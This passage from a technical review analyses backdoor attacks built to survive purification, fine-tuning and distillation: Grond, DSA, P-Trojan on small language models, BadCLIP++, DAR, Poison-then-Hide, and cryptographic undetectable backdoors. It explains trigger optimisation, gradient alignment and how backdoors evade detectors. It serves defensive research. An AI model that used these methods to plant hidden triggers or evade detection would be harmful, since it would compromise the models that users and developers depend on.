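Xu, Liu and colleagues compared Grond with 12 other attacks and assembled 17 defences. Nine of the defences purify the model, five detect backdoored models, two detect triggered inputs, and one searches the training data for poison. The table shows average ASRs for some of the attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a 5% poisoning rate. AdvDoor is an earlier attack that also uses an adversarial perturbation as its trigger.

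| Attack | No defence | Four pruning defences | Five fine-tuning defences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grond | 98.04% | 91.71% | 93.44% |
| Narcissus | 99.64% | 84.53% | 64.19% |
| Blended | 100% | 39.71% | 62.04% |
| AdvDoor | 100% | 44.56% | 57.38% |
| Adap-Blend | 99.67% | 66.10% | 33.34% |
| BadNets | 100% | 33.90% | 29.81% |
| WaNet | 99.37% | 2.59% | 1.55% |

These averages understate the difference between Grond and the rest. A defender needs only one method that works, and each of the 12 other attacks failed against at least one of the nine defences. Blended, for example, averaged 62.0% after the five fine-tuning defences, but its ASR was about 100% after three of them and less than 9% after the other two. Grond's lowest ASR under any of the nine was 80.1%. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, it still averaged 84.8% after the fine-tuning defences.

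However, the result depends on the network. FT-SAM reduced Grond's ASR on a DenseNet-121 to 23.9% when the trigger came from a ResNet-18 surrogate, and to 16.9% when it came from another DenseNet-121. I-BAU reduced it to 14.5% on a VGG16 with a ResNet-18 surrogate. A supplier could catch such failures of the attack before release, but only for defences that already exist. PAM, which Min and colleagues designed to move a model farther from its backdoored weights, was not among the 17 defences.

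Backdoors seemed especially hard to remove from transformers, the type of network behind most recent large models. Xu, Liu and colleagues adapted the injection step to weaken attention heads, the units through which a transformer relates parts of its input. The ASR was above 85% on all the transformers tested after each of three fine-tuning defences. But the trigger could be twice as strong as in the main CIFAR-10 tests, and the researchers did not test other attacks on these networks. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, fine-tuning also failed to remove a different backdoor from a vision transformer, so part of the result may be due to the networks rather than the attack.

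Grond also did well against methods that only look for signs of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse flagged five of 20 Grond models at 5% poisoning, and two newer detectors flagged none.

CT, a defence that searches for poisoned training images, had more mixed results against Grond. It trains a network on the suspect data together with clean images that have random labels. The random labels disrupt how the network learns normal classes but leave a typical trigger's link to its target class intact, so any images the network still classifies correctly are likely to be poisoned. At a 5% poisoning rate, CT found 2,499 of Grond's 2,500 poisoned images, with 671 false alarms. At 1%, it found 208 of 500, with 6,690 false alarms, whereas it found all 500 BadNets images with 73 false alarms. The random labels probably disrupt the effect of Grond's trigger too, because the trigger contains features of the target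 class.

CT could therefore expose the attack in the same 5% setting that produced the 93.44% average, but only to someone with access to the training data.

### Does the trigger work on a clean model?

A high ASR after purification raises the same problem as the search for altered triggers. Grond's trigger was optimised to fool a clean surrogate, so it might also fool an unpoisoned victim model. Xu, Liu and colleagues do not report its ASR on such a model, but some of their other results provide indirect evidence.

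The most useful comparison is with AdvDoor, which Xu, Liu and colleagues tested with the same trigger and target class as Grond but without the injection step. After FT-SAM, AdvDoor had an ASR of 1.2% and Grond had an ASR of 80.1%. If the trigger fooled ResNet-18 models in general, it should have fooled the purified AdvDoor model too. The researchers also removed the injection step from Grond on a different network, InceptionNeXt. The ASR after FT-SAM was 92.0% with the step and 2.4% without it.

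The evidence is weaker for the other defences. AdvDoor's ASR was about 100% after both FST and BTI-DBF, so Grond's similar results against them cannot be credited to the injection step. Either AdvDoor's backdoor also survived, or the trigger works on these models without a backdoor. Grond's average 36-point advantage over AdvDoor comes entirely from the results against ordinary fine-tuning, FT-SAM and I-BAU.

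On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Grond did not outperform AdvDoor even after FT-SAM. AdvDoor had an ASR of 98.9% and Grond 95.1%. Xu, Liu and colleagues had shortened FT-SAM's training on this dataset because the default settings reduced clean accuracy to 46.5%. The shorter training may have been too weak to remove AdvDoor's backdoor, but ruling out an ordinary adversarial effect would again require testing the trigger on a clean model.

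Xu, Liu and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify images correctly despite small perturbations designed to mislead it. It is a natural defence against Grond because Grond's trigger is such a perturbation. On a ResNet-18, accuracy under a standard adversarial attack rose from 3.8% to 62.2%, while Grond's ASR fell only from 98.0% to 89.7%. Clean accuracy dropped by about five points. They conclude that adversarial training does not reduce the ASR, although the ASR fell from 81.1% to 64.3% on a DenseNet-121.

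The ResNet-18 figures give the best evidence that the trigger exploits a real backdoor. The model still classified 62.2% of images correctly under the standard attack, which searched for a separate perturbation for each image. Grond's single fixed pattern sent 89.7% of images from the other nine classes to the target class, so the model's accuracy on triggered images would be only about 19% even if it classified all the rest correctly. If both attacks had the same limit on pixel changes, an ordinary weakness should have been easier to exploit with perturbations tailored to each image. The much greater effect of the fixed pattern suggests that the model had learned to respond to that pattern in particular.

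### Without control of training

Grond's results apply to a dishonest supplier. Xu, Liu and colleagues also tried to get a similar effect by data poisoning alone. They dropped the injection step and added the trigger to some images from other classes, keeping the correct labels, much as in Adap-Blend. The most successful version had an ASR of 90.8% before any defence but only 5.8% after CLP. The other versions did worse. This shows that Grond's durability depended on more than its trigger, but a test of one design against one defence does not rule out a durable attack by data poisoning.

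Adding the injection step to other backdoors (BadNets, Blended, AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-Blend) also made them noticeably more resistant to ANP, a pruning defence. WaNet, Input-Aware and BPP gained much less resistance. Xu, Liu and colleagues suspect that these three need prominent internal features because their triggers change the image so little.

Narcissus is the best candidate for a durable data-poisoning attack in the main comparison. It needs no control of training, and its ASR was 97.8% after CLP and 98.1% after BTI-DBF, but 24.0% after FT-SAM. Its trigger, like Grond's, contains features of the target class, so testing the trigger on a clean model would be an important control here too.

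### Placing triggers where clean images are rare

The Density-aware Sample-specific Attack (DSA) (Wang, Li and Wong, 2026) also needs no control of training. Fine-tuning can correct a model only where there are clean images to learn from, so DSA is designed to place triggered images in regions that contain few clean ones.

Their analysis assumes that the victim's model learns the poisoned data perfectly. Let p(x) be the density of clean images at x, q(x) the density of triggered images, and ρ the poisoning rate. If a clean model would give x no chance of belonging to the target class, the poisoned model assigns that class the probability

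ρq(x) / ((1 − ρ)p(x) + ρq(x))

If ρ is 1%, the probability of the target class is 1% where clean and triggered images are equally dense, but about 91% where clean images are a thousand times less dense than triggered ones. Triggers therefore work better in regions with few clean images, and having fewer clean images nearby also limits the damage to clean accuracy.

DSA trains a generator that makes a different perturbation for each image, changing each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. Training alternates between estimating the ratio of p to q for the current triggers and adjusting the triggers to improve the attack. Neither step includes a defence, so DSA is adaptive in a looser sense than Grond. It targets a general limitation of fine-tuning rather than training against any particular method.

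The formula describes the model before purification, so it does not prove that the backdoor will survive. Wang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning uses too few clean images near the triggers to correct the model there. But their explanation concerns the model's features, and they define their densities over the images themselves. An image with unusual pixels could still have ordinary features, so fine-tuning on other images could change how the model classifies it. The evidence that the backdoor survives therefore comes from the experiments.

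The table shows ASRs after FST. The last column gives the highest ASR that any of six other attacks reached at any of the three poisoning rates.

| Dataset | DSA, 5% poisoned | DSA, 1% poisoned | DSA, 0.5% poisoned | Best other attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 79.4% | 60.2% | 13.8% |
| GTSRB | 52.2% | 40.2% | 71.3% | 0.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.8% | 43.3% | 31.5% | 6.8% |

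DSA's advantage was less consistent under simpler forms of fine-tuning. On GTSRB with 5% poisoning, DSA had a lower ASR than the older SSBA attack (74.8% against 90.1%) after fine-tuning only the layers that produce the features. Wang and colleagues cite FT-SAM and I-BAU as defences that defeat existing attacks, but they did not test DSA against either.

They did not compare DSA with Grond, and the two sets of experiments are too different to show which attack is stronger. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a ResNet-18, Blended had an ASR of 2.1% after FST in the DSA experiments and 100% in those by Xu, Liu and colleagues. The defender had twice as much clean data in the DSA experiments. The Blended trigger may also have differed, because Xu, Liu and colleagues blended in random noise.

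An attacker who can only poison data must also get past any defences the developer applies before training. SampDetox, a method for cleaning suspect data, reduced DSA's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from nearly 100% to 17.0%, which was still more than twice the rate of any other attack tested.

Wang and colleagues did not test DSA's triggers on a model that was never poisoned. This control is important because part of the generator's objective rewards perturbations that make a clean reference classifier choose the target class. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, they replaced this classifier with progressively simpler ones. The ASR before defence was above 99% with every classifier, but the ASR after FST was 87.1% with the most capable classifier and 43.9% with the simplest.

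They suggest that simpler classifiers produce backdoors that depend on a limited set of features, which fine-tuning can disrupt more easily. Another possibility is that a more capable classifier helps the generator find perturbations that fool clean networks in general. These perturbations would still work after FST removed the backdoor, so the ASR would overstate how much of the backdoor survived.

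## Backdoors built to outlast further training

A backdoor is persistent if its original trigger still works after the model's new owner trains it on clean data. The attacker does nothing after releasing the model. Reactivation, by contrast, requires someone to bring back a backdoor that has stopped working.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) measure persistence by dividing the attack success rate (ASR) after the owner's training by the ASR at release. This can make a weak attack look strong. BadEdit, which plants a backdoor by editing a language model's weights directly, had an ASR of 53% at release in one of their models and 52% after two rounds of clean training. Its persistence was therefore 98%, even though the trigger failed almost half the time.

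Grond resists fine-tuning by spreading a backdoor across many neurons. Several newer attacks are instead designed so that clean training leaves the backdoor intact or even strengthens it.

### What one clean training step does to a backdoor

Let C be the model's loss on clean examples and B its loss on triggered ones, which is low when the backdoor works. Their gradients at the current weights θ are g_C and g_B. A clean training step with learning rate η moves the weights to θ − ηg_C. If the step is small, B changes by its slope times the distance moved:

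B(θ − ηg_C) − B(θ) ≈ −η⟨g_C, g_B⟩

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their inner product ⟨g_C, g_B⟩ is positive, and a step that improves the model on clean examples also strengthens the backdoor. When the gradients conflict, the inner product is negative and clean training weakens the backdoor.

This approximation ignores the curvature of B. If κ is an upper limit on that curvature along the step, then

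B(θ − ηg_C) − B(θ) ≤ −η⟨g_C, g_B⟩ + ½κη²‖g_C‖²

Doubling the learning rate doubles the first term but quadruples the second. Suppose a model has two weights, with g_C = (2, 0), g_B = (1, 1) and κ = 4. The inner product is 2. At a learning rate of 0.1, the change in B is at most −0.2 + 0.08 = −0.12, so the backdoor gets stronger. At 0.5, the upper bound is −1 + 2 = +1, so the backdoor may get weaker even though the gradients are aligned. The bound guarantees a stronger backdoor only for learning rates below 0.25. If g_B were (−1, 1), even a small step would weaken the backdoor.

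The size of g_B matters as well as its direction. A thoroughly trained backdoor is near a minimum of B, where g_B is almost zero and only curvature matters, as in the analysis by Wei and colleagues. Alignment starts to help the attacker once clean training has moved the model off that minimum. Both gradients also change as the weights move, so gradients that are aligned at the first step may not be aligned at the thousandth. The guarantee that alignment provides may also not apply to super-fine-tuning, which deliberately uses large steps.

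### P-Trojan and the choice of trigger

Cui and colleagues consider a supplier who plants a backdoor in a language model and has no influence over how users train it later. In their attack, P-Trojan, the trigger is a short run of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) at the end of a prompt. The attacker searches for the trigger that maximises

cos(G_C, G_B) = ⟨G_C, G_B⟩ / (‖G_C‖ · ‖G_B‖)

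where G_C and G_B are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the outputs of the model's last layer. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The attacker then trains the model on clean and poisoned examples in the ordinary way.

In the main experiments, the clean task was to classify film reviews from SST-2 as positive or negative, and the trigger made the model refuse to answer. The poisoning rate was 40%, which is feasible for a supplier but not for someone slipping examples into another developer's data.

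In the smallest model, an arbitrary trigger of rare tokens had a cosine of 0.20, and fine-tuning on clean SST-2 data lowered its ASR from 100% to 70%. P-Trojan's trigger had a cosine of 0.60, and its ASR stayed at 100%. This difference could come from alignment or from the general benefit of optimising a trigger, so Cui and colleagues also tested a trigger optimised only to lower the backdoor loss. The table shows ASRs at release, after fine-tuning on clean SST-2 data, and after further training on maths and programming.

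| Model | Trigger optimised for | At release | After SST-2 | After maths and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Low backdoor loss | 100% | 91% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Alignment | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Low backdoor loss | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Alignment | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Low backdoor loss | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Alignment | 100% | 100% | 100% |

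The results in the last column depend on how the user trains the model. For the two larger models, Cui and colleagues mixed 2,000 clean SST-2 examples into the maths and code data, a technique called replay that developers use to stop a model from forgetting earlier tasks. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, replay raised the ASR from 67% to 100% and accuracy on SST-2 from 80.8% to 87.8%. Freezing part of the model also gave an ASR of 100%, but accuracy on the programming task was only 9.8%.

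These results fit the first-order argument. The attacker aligned the backdoor's gradients with those of the sentiment task, but nothing aligns them with the gradients of maths problems. Users who preserve the model's old skill therefore also preserve the backdoor.

The formal analysis is weaker than the experiments. Cui and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning cannot raise the backdoor loss if the gradients are perfectly aligned. But their bound contains a term that grows with the square of the weight change, so the conclusion holds only for small changes. They align gradients at the last layer's outputs, and the angle between the corresponding weight gradients can differ. They also choose the trigger before poisoning the model, and poisoning changes the gradients again.

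P-Trojan had an ASR of 98% after the user trained the model on maths and code and then on SST-2, and 100% when the attacker targeted a maths task instead of SST-2. The backdoor was easier to detect than to remove. BadActs, a detector that looks for unusual internal activations, caught 99% of triggered prompts while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones.

### BadCLIP++ and its forgetting bound

In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to CLIP. Their trigger is a small patch that looks like a QR code, and the target is "banana". They poison 0.3% of 500,000 image–caption pairs and optimise the patch so that the features of triggered images form a tight cluster close to those of real bananas.

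This closeness is the basis of their theorem. Let u be the difference between the average features of banana images and those of other images, with length m. Let Δ be the gap between the average triggered image and the average banana, with length at most ε. Liang and colleagues represent the clean gradient in feature space by u and the backdoor gradient by u + Δ, so

⟨u, u + Δ⟩ = m² + ⟨u, Δ⟩ ≥ m(m − ε)

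The gradients do not conflict as long as the distance from triggered images to the bananas, ε, is smaller than the distance from the bananas to everything else, m. For gradients with respect to the weights, the condition is m > cε, where c measures how unevenly weight changes affect different directions in feature space. With m = 10 and ε = 2, the theorem applies if c is below 5. In a real network, c may be much larger. The vectors u and u + Δ are also simplified versions of the gradients of CLIP's loss.

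Liang and colleagues also measured the angle between the clean and backdoor gradients directly. Its cosine averaged 0.035 and was positive in 75% of batches, compared with about zero and 42% for BadCLIP, their earlier attack. The new attack therefore shifts the gradients in the intended direction, but they are still almost perpendicular on average and conflict in a quarter of batches.

Their forgetting bound, the inequality with the curvature term above, limits how much one clean step can raise the backdoor loss, but not how far ASR can fall over a whole training run. They estimated the largest curvature of the backdoor loss at 160,000, about half that of BadCLIP. With a cosine of 0.035 and gradients of equal length, the bound rules out a rise in the backdoor loss only for learning rates up to about 2 × 0.035 / 160,000, or 4 × 10⁻⁷. This limit is conservative because the loss curves less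 in most directions than the maximum used in the bound. Even so, the theorem covers only very small steps and cannot by itself explain why the backdoor survives ordinary fine-tuning.

The experiments give stronger support. The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) after four fine-tuning defences. CleanerCLIP is a successor to CleanCLIP, and TSC uses symmetries among a network's weights.

| Attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | TSC |
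| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 64.52% | 17.13% | 38.77% | 93.89% |
| BadCLIP | 92.50% | 89.60% | 1.61% | 96.57% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 99.98% | 96.32% | 99.99% |

Liang and colleagues' tables show an attack success rate (ASR) above 99.90% under only four of 19 defences, although they write that it stays above that level under all 19. For 11 of the others, which detect poisoned models, triggered inputs or poisoned data, they report detection scores instead of ASRs. SafeCLIP, one of the remaining four, trains a model cautiously on suspect data. It reduced the ASR to 0.37%, but clean accuracy was 15.2%, compared with 58.9% without the defence.

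Some of the backdoor's persistence depends on the attacker controlling the training process. With poisoned data alone, the attack success rate was 93.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 81.1% after CleanCLIP. Both rates rose to almost 100% when the attacker added training terms that keep poisoned images close to their captions and the model's weights close to their original values.

The main results do not include the trigger's ASR on a clean CLIP model. This matters because the attacker optimises the patch on a clean model to resemble "banana", so it could work partly as an ordinary adversarial example. BadCLIP's patch was optimised in a similar way and mostly failed after CleanerCLIP fine-tuning, which suggests that such patches do not automatically work on fine-tuned models. But the two patches differ, so only testing this trigger on a clean model would settle the question.

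### Rules that clean data already contain

Conventional backdoors fade in clean training partly because the trigger never appears in clean data. The trigger's absence matters even more in knowledge distillation than in fine-tuning. In distillation, a user trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher, on clean images, so the student is never trained on the teacher's response to the trigger. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, confirmed the effect on ImageNet. The ASR of BadNets fell from 99.1% in a ResNet-50 teacher to 0.1% in its ResNet-18 student, and the ASRs of Blended, WaNet and Refool also fell below 1%.

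Their own attack, DAR (Discover-and-Relabel), uses a trigger that already occurs in ordinary images. Let φ(x) be some simple part of an image, either a small patch in one corner or the lowest spatial frequencies, which carry broad variations in brightness and colour. The attacker finds a pattern p that many images nearly share, and defines the rule

R(x) = 1 if d(φ(x), p) < t, and 0 otherwise

where d is a distance and t a threshold. The attacker relabels the images that satisfy the rule as the target class and leaves their pixels alone. Later, replacing φ(x) with p in any image triggers the backdoor.

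Some of the clean images used for distillation also satisfy the rule. The teacher assigns them to the target class, and the student learns to do the same, so it acquires the backdoor through the user's clean data. In two teacher–student pairs, the students had ASRs between 94.8% and 99.0%. Students with quite different architectures, including a small vision transformer, had ASRs between 84.6% and 96.2%.

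Lee and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the images used for distillation. The backdoor transferred with everyday photographs from another dataset and with computer-generated images. With images from 50 ImageNet classes, the attack success rate was at least 94.7% when the target class was included and 0% when it was excluded. They attribute the zero to the loss of images that support the rule. However, the backdoor also transferred with the computer-generated images, which probably contained few genuine examples of the target class. A simpler explanation may be that a student trained on 50 other classes does not learn to predict the missing one.

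A defender might be able to expose the attack by counting predictions per class, although Lee and colleagues did not try this. Some ordinary images satisfy the rule, so the teacher should misclassify them without any action by the attacker. The version that uses frequencies relabelled 3% of the training images. If the teacher follows the rule on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, it will put about 1,500 of them in the target class, which has only 50 genuine members. The accuracy figures suggest that it does follow the rule. A clean ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of images correctly, so misclassifying 3% of all images should lower accuracy by about 2.3 points, and the observed drop was 2.1. For the corner-patch version, which relabelled 5%, the expected drop is 3.8 points and the observed drop was 3.6.

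They also ran a range of standard defences, most of them using 1% of ImageNet as clean data. The table gives the attack success rates (ASRs) after each defence. OTBR, one of these defences, merges a model with a pruned copy of itself.

| Defence | Frequency rule, ResNet-50 | Corner patch, ResNet-50 | Frequency rule, ResNet-18 | Corner patch, ResNet-18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.8% | 35.2% | 3.0% | 21.6% |
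| Fine-Pruning | 100% | 43.6% | 97.3% | 50.8% |
| SAU | 100% | 99.8% | 65.7% | 95.5% |
| CLP | 99.9% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| OTBR | 100% | 100% | 96.4% | 96.2% |

A backdoor that survives distillation will not necessarily survive other defences, since CLP completely removed the corner-patch version. After fine-tuning, DAR had an ASR of 99.8% and Blended had one of 99.9%, so this result does not show that DAR is unusually durable.

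Lee and colleagues did not test their triggers on a clean model, but this omission is less serious than for BadCLIP++ because the attacker picks p from the images alone, without optimising it to fool any network. The attack also worked with three different target classes, which would be hard to explain if the pattern naturally resembled one of them.

### Backdoors that wait for fine-tuning

A model with a fine-tuning-activated backdoor does not respond to the trigger when it is released, but fine-tuning it on clean data activates the backdoor. Users who fine-tune a downloaded model as a precaution assume the opposite, that any backdoor is strongest before they start.

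*Poison-then-Hide* builds on several such attacks. Gloaguen and colleagues introduced FAB (Finetuning-Activated Backdoor) for language models in 2025. It uses meta-learning. The attacker simulates the user's fine-tuning and adjusts the released weights based on how the resulting model behaves. Hibernated Backdoor aligns clean and malicious gradients during fine-tuning. Both attacks assume the user's task is similar to the one the model originally learned.

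*Poison-then-Hide* tested FAB and Hibernated Backdoor on a harder case, and neither worked well. It fine-tuned all of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on RESISC, a set of satellite and aerial scenes in 45 classes. FAB's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 97.3% before fine-tuning to 22.4% afterwards, the opposite of what an attacker wants. Hibernated Backdoor reached only 12.3%. Aligning a backdoor with one task's gradients helps little if the user trains on another task.

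Poison-then-Hide has three stages. The attacker first collects data resembling the user's task, fine-tunes K copies of the clean model on it, and looks for a faint trigger δ that works on all of them:

min over δ of L_base(f, δ) + λ · (1/K) Σₖ E[ℓ(fₖ(x + δ), y*)], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here f is the original model, f₁ to f_K are the fine-tuned copies, and L_base penalises a trigger that already works on f. In the second stage, the attacker trains the released model on the user's likely task and the backdoor together. In the third, they suppress the backdoor with the penalty

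max(0, m + z_{y*} − max_{k≠y*} z_k)

where z_k is the model's score for class k on a triggered image. The penalty disappears once some other class beats the target by a margin m. Other terms in the last two stages keep the model close to the original.

On RESISC, the attack success rate was 0.01% before the user's fine-tuning and 87.1% after it. The low first figure is weak evidence that the backdoor was well hidden, because the model's accuracy on RESISC was then 2.1%, about the level of guessing. A model that cannot yet recognise a parking lot will rarely label a triggered image "parking lot", whether or not it has a backdoor.

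The mathematical analysis in *Poison-then-Hide* does not explain why the backdoor returns. The best clue comes from models that the researchers saved at different points in the second stage. Models that had learned the clean task better tended to have a higher ASR after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.54. The researchers suggest that the backdoor in these models relies on the same features as the task, which makes it harder for fine-tuning to erase. But learning the task is not enough, because the Hibernated Backdoor attack failed even though its models reached 68% accuracy on RESISC before fine-tuning.

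The researchers report an attack success rate (ASR) of up to 97%, which matches their result on Camelyon17, where the model decides whether a tissue image shows a tumour. The ASR there includes images that already belong to the target class, so an older attack with essentially no effect still scored 51%. FAB and Hibernated Backdoor both scored 97%. On house-number digits, all three attacks scored between 52% and 54%. Poison-then-Hide therefore has an advantage mainly in tasks with more classes and larger shifts from the original training.

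The attack also depends on guessing the user's task. The trigger changed 87.5% of eligible predictions to the target when the attacker prepared with RESISC, a collection of aerial images, and the user fine-tuned on a different aerial collection. The best older attack changed 17.9%. When the attacker prepared with photographs of house numbers and the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the trigger changed 0.04% of eligible predictions.

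The clean-model control is especially important here because the attacker optimises the trigger to fool clean fine-tuned models. The researchers planted three other triggers, including random noise, and all three faded during fine-tuning. One would expect this if the successful trigger fooled any model fine-tuned for the task, poisoned or not.

In another experiment, however, the researchers added some of the images that the attacker had poisoned to the user's data, without the trigger and with their correct labels. The ASR fell from 99.7% with none of these images to an average of 7.2% with three-quarters of them, while the model's accuracy stayed about the same. A trigger that fooled fine-tuned models in general should have kept working, so the poisoning probably does contribute to the attack's success. The researchers do not report a test on a never-poisoned model, which would show how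 much it contributes.

Defences that seemed to work before fine-tuning often failed after it. MIMIC, which cleans a suspect encoder by distillation from a clean reference encoder, cut the attack success rate (ASR) on RESISC to 0.3%, but the ASR rose to 19.9% when the user fine-tuned the cleaned encoder. Pruning before fine-tuning left an ASR of 60.5%. MARTINI, which reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to resist it, left an ASR of 81.5%. CLIP-Inspector, a defence built for CLIP, did much better, flagging all five poisoned CLIP models and reducing the ASR to 2.2% with 95.1% clean accuracy.

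### Large steps and other missing tests

Each idea undermines a different assumption behind fine-tuning as a defence. Aligned gradients undermine the assumption that learning the clean task works against the backdoor. DAR undermines the assumption that clean data lack the trigger, and Poison-then-Hide undermines the assumption that fine-tuning can only make a model safer. How well each attack succeeds depends on the defences it was tested against.

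| Attack | Methods that change or retrain the model | Methods that detect or filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P-Trojan | Fine-tuning on the same task and on others, with replay or frozen weights | BadActs |
| BadCLIP++ | Four fine-tuning defences and four for training on suspect data | Three for models, five for inputs, three for training data |
| DAR | Distillation, fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, SAU, CLP, OTBR | STRIP, Spectral |
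| Poison-then-Hide | Fine-Pruning, MIMIC, MARTINI, CLIP-Inspector's repair | Neural Cleanse, DECREE, DeDe, CLIP-Inspector |

None of these evaluations includes super-fine-tuning, FT-SAM, FST or PAM. For the attacks that rely on alignment, super-fine-tuning and PAM are the most important omissions. The theory behind these attacks applies only while the weights stay close to their starting values, and both methods aim to move them far away. Cui and colleagues and Liang and colleagues therefore leave open whether their backdoors would survive either method.

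Results for DAR, which does not use alignment, hint at the effect of large weight changes. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the ASR of its frequency version on ResNet-18 from 100% to 3.0%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 68.2% to 54.7%. On ResNet-50, where the ASR stayed at 99.8%, accuracy fell by only 5.5 points. Sha and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they raised the learning rate. Lee and colleagues do not report how far the weights moved, so the similarity may be a coincidence. A direct test would fine-tune each backdoored model at several learning rates, and do the same with a clean model to measure how much the higher rates alone lower accuracy.

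## What undetectable backdoors prove

Researchers have judged every attack so far by experiments with particular defences, so a new defence could always change the result. A separate line of work uses cryptography to prove results about all efficient algorithms at once, including ones that nobody has written yet. An algorithm is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most of these proofs concern detection, which is easy to confuse with two other properties:

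- A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the model from one that an honest trainer could have produced.
- It is unremovable if no purification method eliminates it at an acceptable cost. The cost matters because a defender with enough clean data can always discard the model and train a new one.
- It is persistent under a given procedure if it survives that procedure, such as 20 epochs of fine-tuning at a certain learning rate.

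Grond's parameter-space stealth is an informal relative of the first property, and attacks that align gradients aim at the third.

### The 2022 theorem

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

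Let h be a model from the honest training procedure and h_b one from the attacker's procedure, each answering +1 or −1. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a nearby x′ for which h_b gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient algorithm A that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor,

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h_b) = 1]|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the security parameter n (roughly, the length of the key) grows. The strength of this guarantee depends on what A can see. With black-box access, A can only send inputs and read the answers. With white-box access, it can also read all the weights.

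The black-box construction works for any classifier and relies on digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but no efficient algorithm can forge one. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. The attacker treats each input as a main part w, a single bit y and a block of n bits σ, and builds

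h_b(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker sets y to the desired answer, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the input. The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so finding a difference would require forging a signature. Even someone who reads the weights of h_b cannot find such an input, and seeing other triggered inputs does not help. But Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check in the weights, so an inspector could recognise it.

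Their white-box results cover much simpler networks. One of these has a single hidden layer of cosines:

h(x) = sign(Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)))

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ from a normal distribution, leaves them fixed, and trains only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker chooses a secret vector s and draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks normal but makes every ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ almost exactly a whole number plus a half. Adding s to an input then shifts the phase of each cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of π, which reverses the sign of every term in the sum and so reverses the model's answer.

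The attacker can run the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. Even for someone who has all the weights and training data, detecting the tampering is at least as hard as solving certain lattice problems, which also underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. But the trigger is the same for every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the trigger is added can subtract one from the other and use the backdoor too.

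Both constructions require the attacker to control the weights or the randomness in training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data cannot get the same advantage over a defender. A training procedure that installs a trigger rule from m labelled examples has, in effect, learned that rule, so poisoning cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with m labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure to reconstruct the rule.

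Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. With a secret designed to make the rule hard to learn, both stayed at chance. The proof assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which the buyer of a suspect model usually lacks. It also covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor.

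### Persistence needs a separate proof

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can make any network immune to gradient descent without changing its answers. The attacker combines three copies of the network with a final unit that takes a majority vote. A small change to any one weight affects at most one copy, so the vote stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero for any loss the user chooses. Super-fine-tuning would also fail, because raising the learning rate has no effect when the gradient is zero.

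This proof applies to networks whose units switch abruptly between 0 and 1, and it does not cover defences that change several weights at once without using gradients, such as pruning. The three identical copies are also conspicuous, and a user who tried to fine-tune the network for a new task would notice that it did not change. The backdoor therefore survives gradient descent, but someone who can read the weights can easily detect it. The 2022 paper left open how far the white-box undetectable backdoors could survive gradient descent.

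If a backdoor is undetectable, a defender without the key cannot efficiently check whether purification has removed it. Let P be any efficient purification method, h the clean model and h_b the backdoored one. If an efficient test could distinguish P(h) from P(h_b), then running P followed by the test would distinguish h from h_b, which contradicts undetectability. P may still have destroyed the backdoor, in which case the attacker would find that the key no longer works.

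### Removing a backdoor without finding it

One defence in the 2022 paper averages a model's outputs over many noisy copies of each input. If the trigger changes the input much less than the noise does, it loses its effect, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out that a supplier can also make the model wrong throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input, with little effect on overall accuracy. The average over that neighbourhood will then be wrong too.

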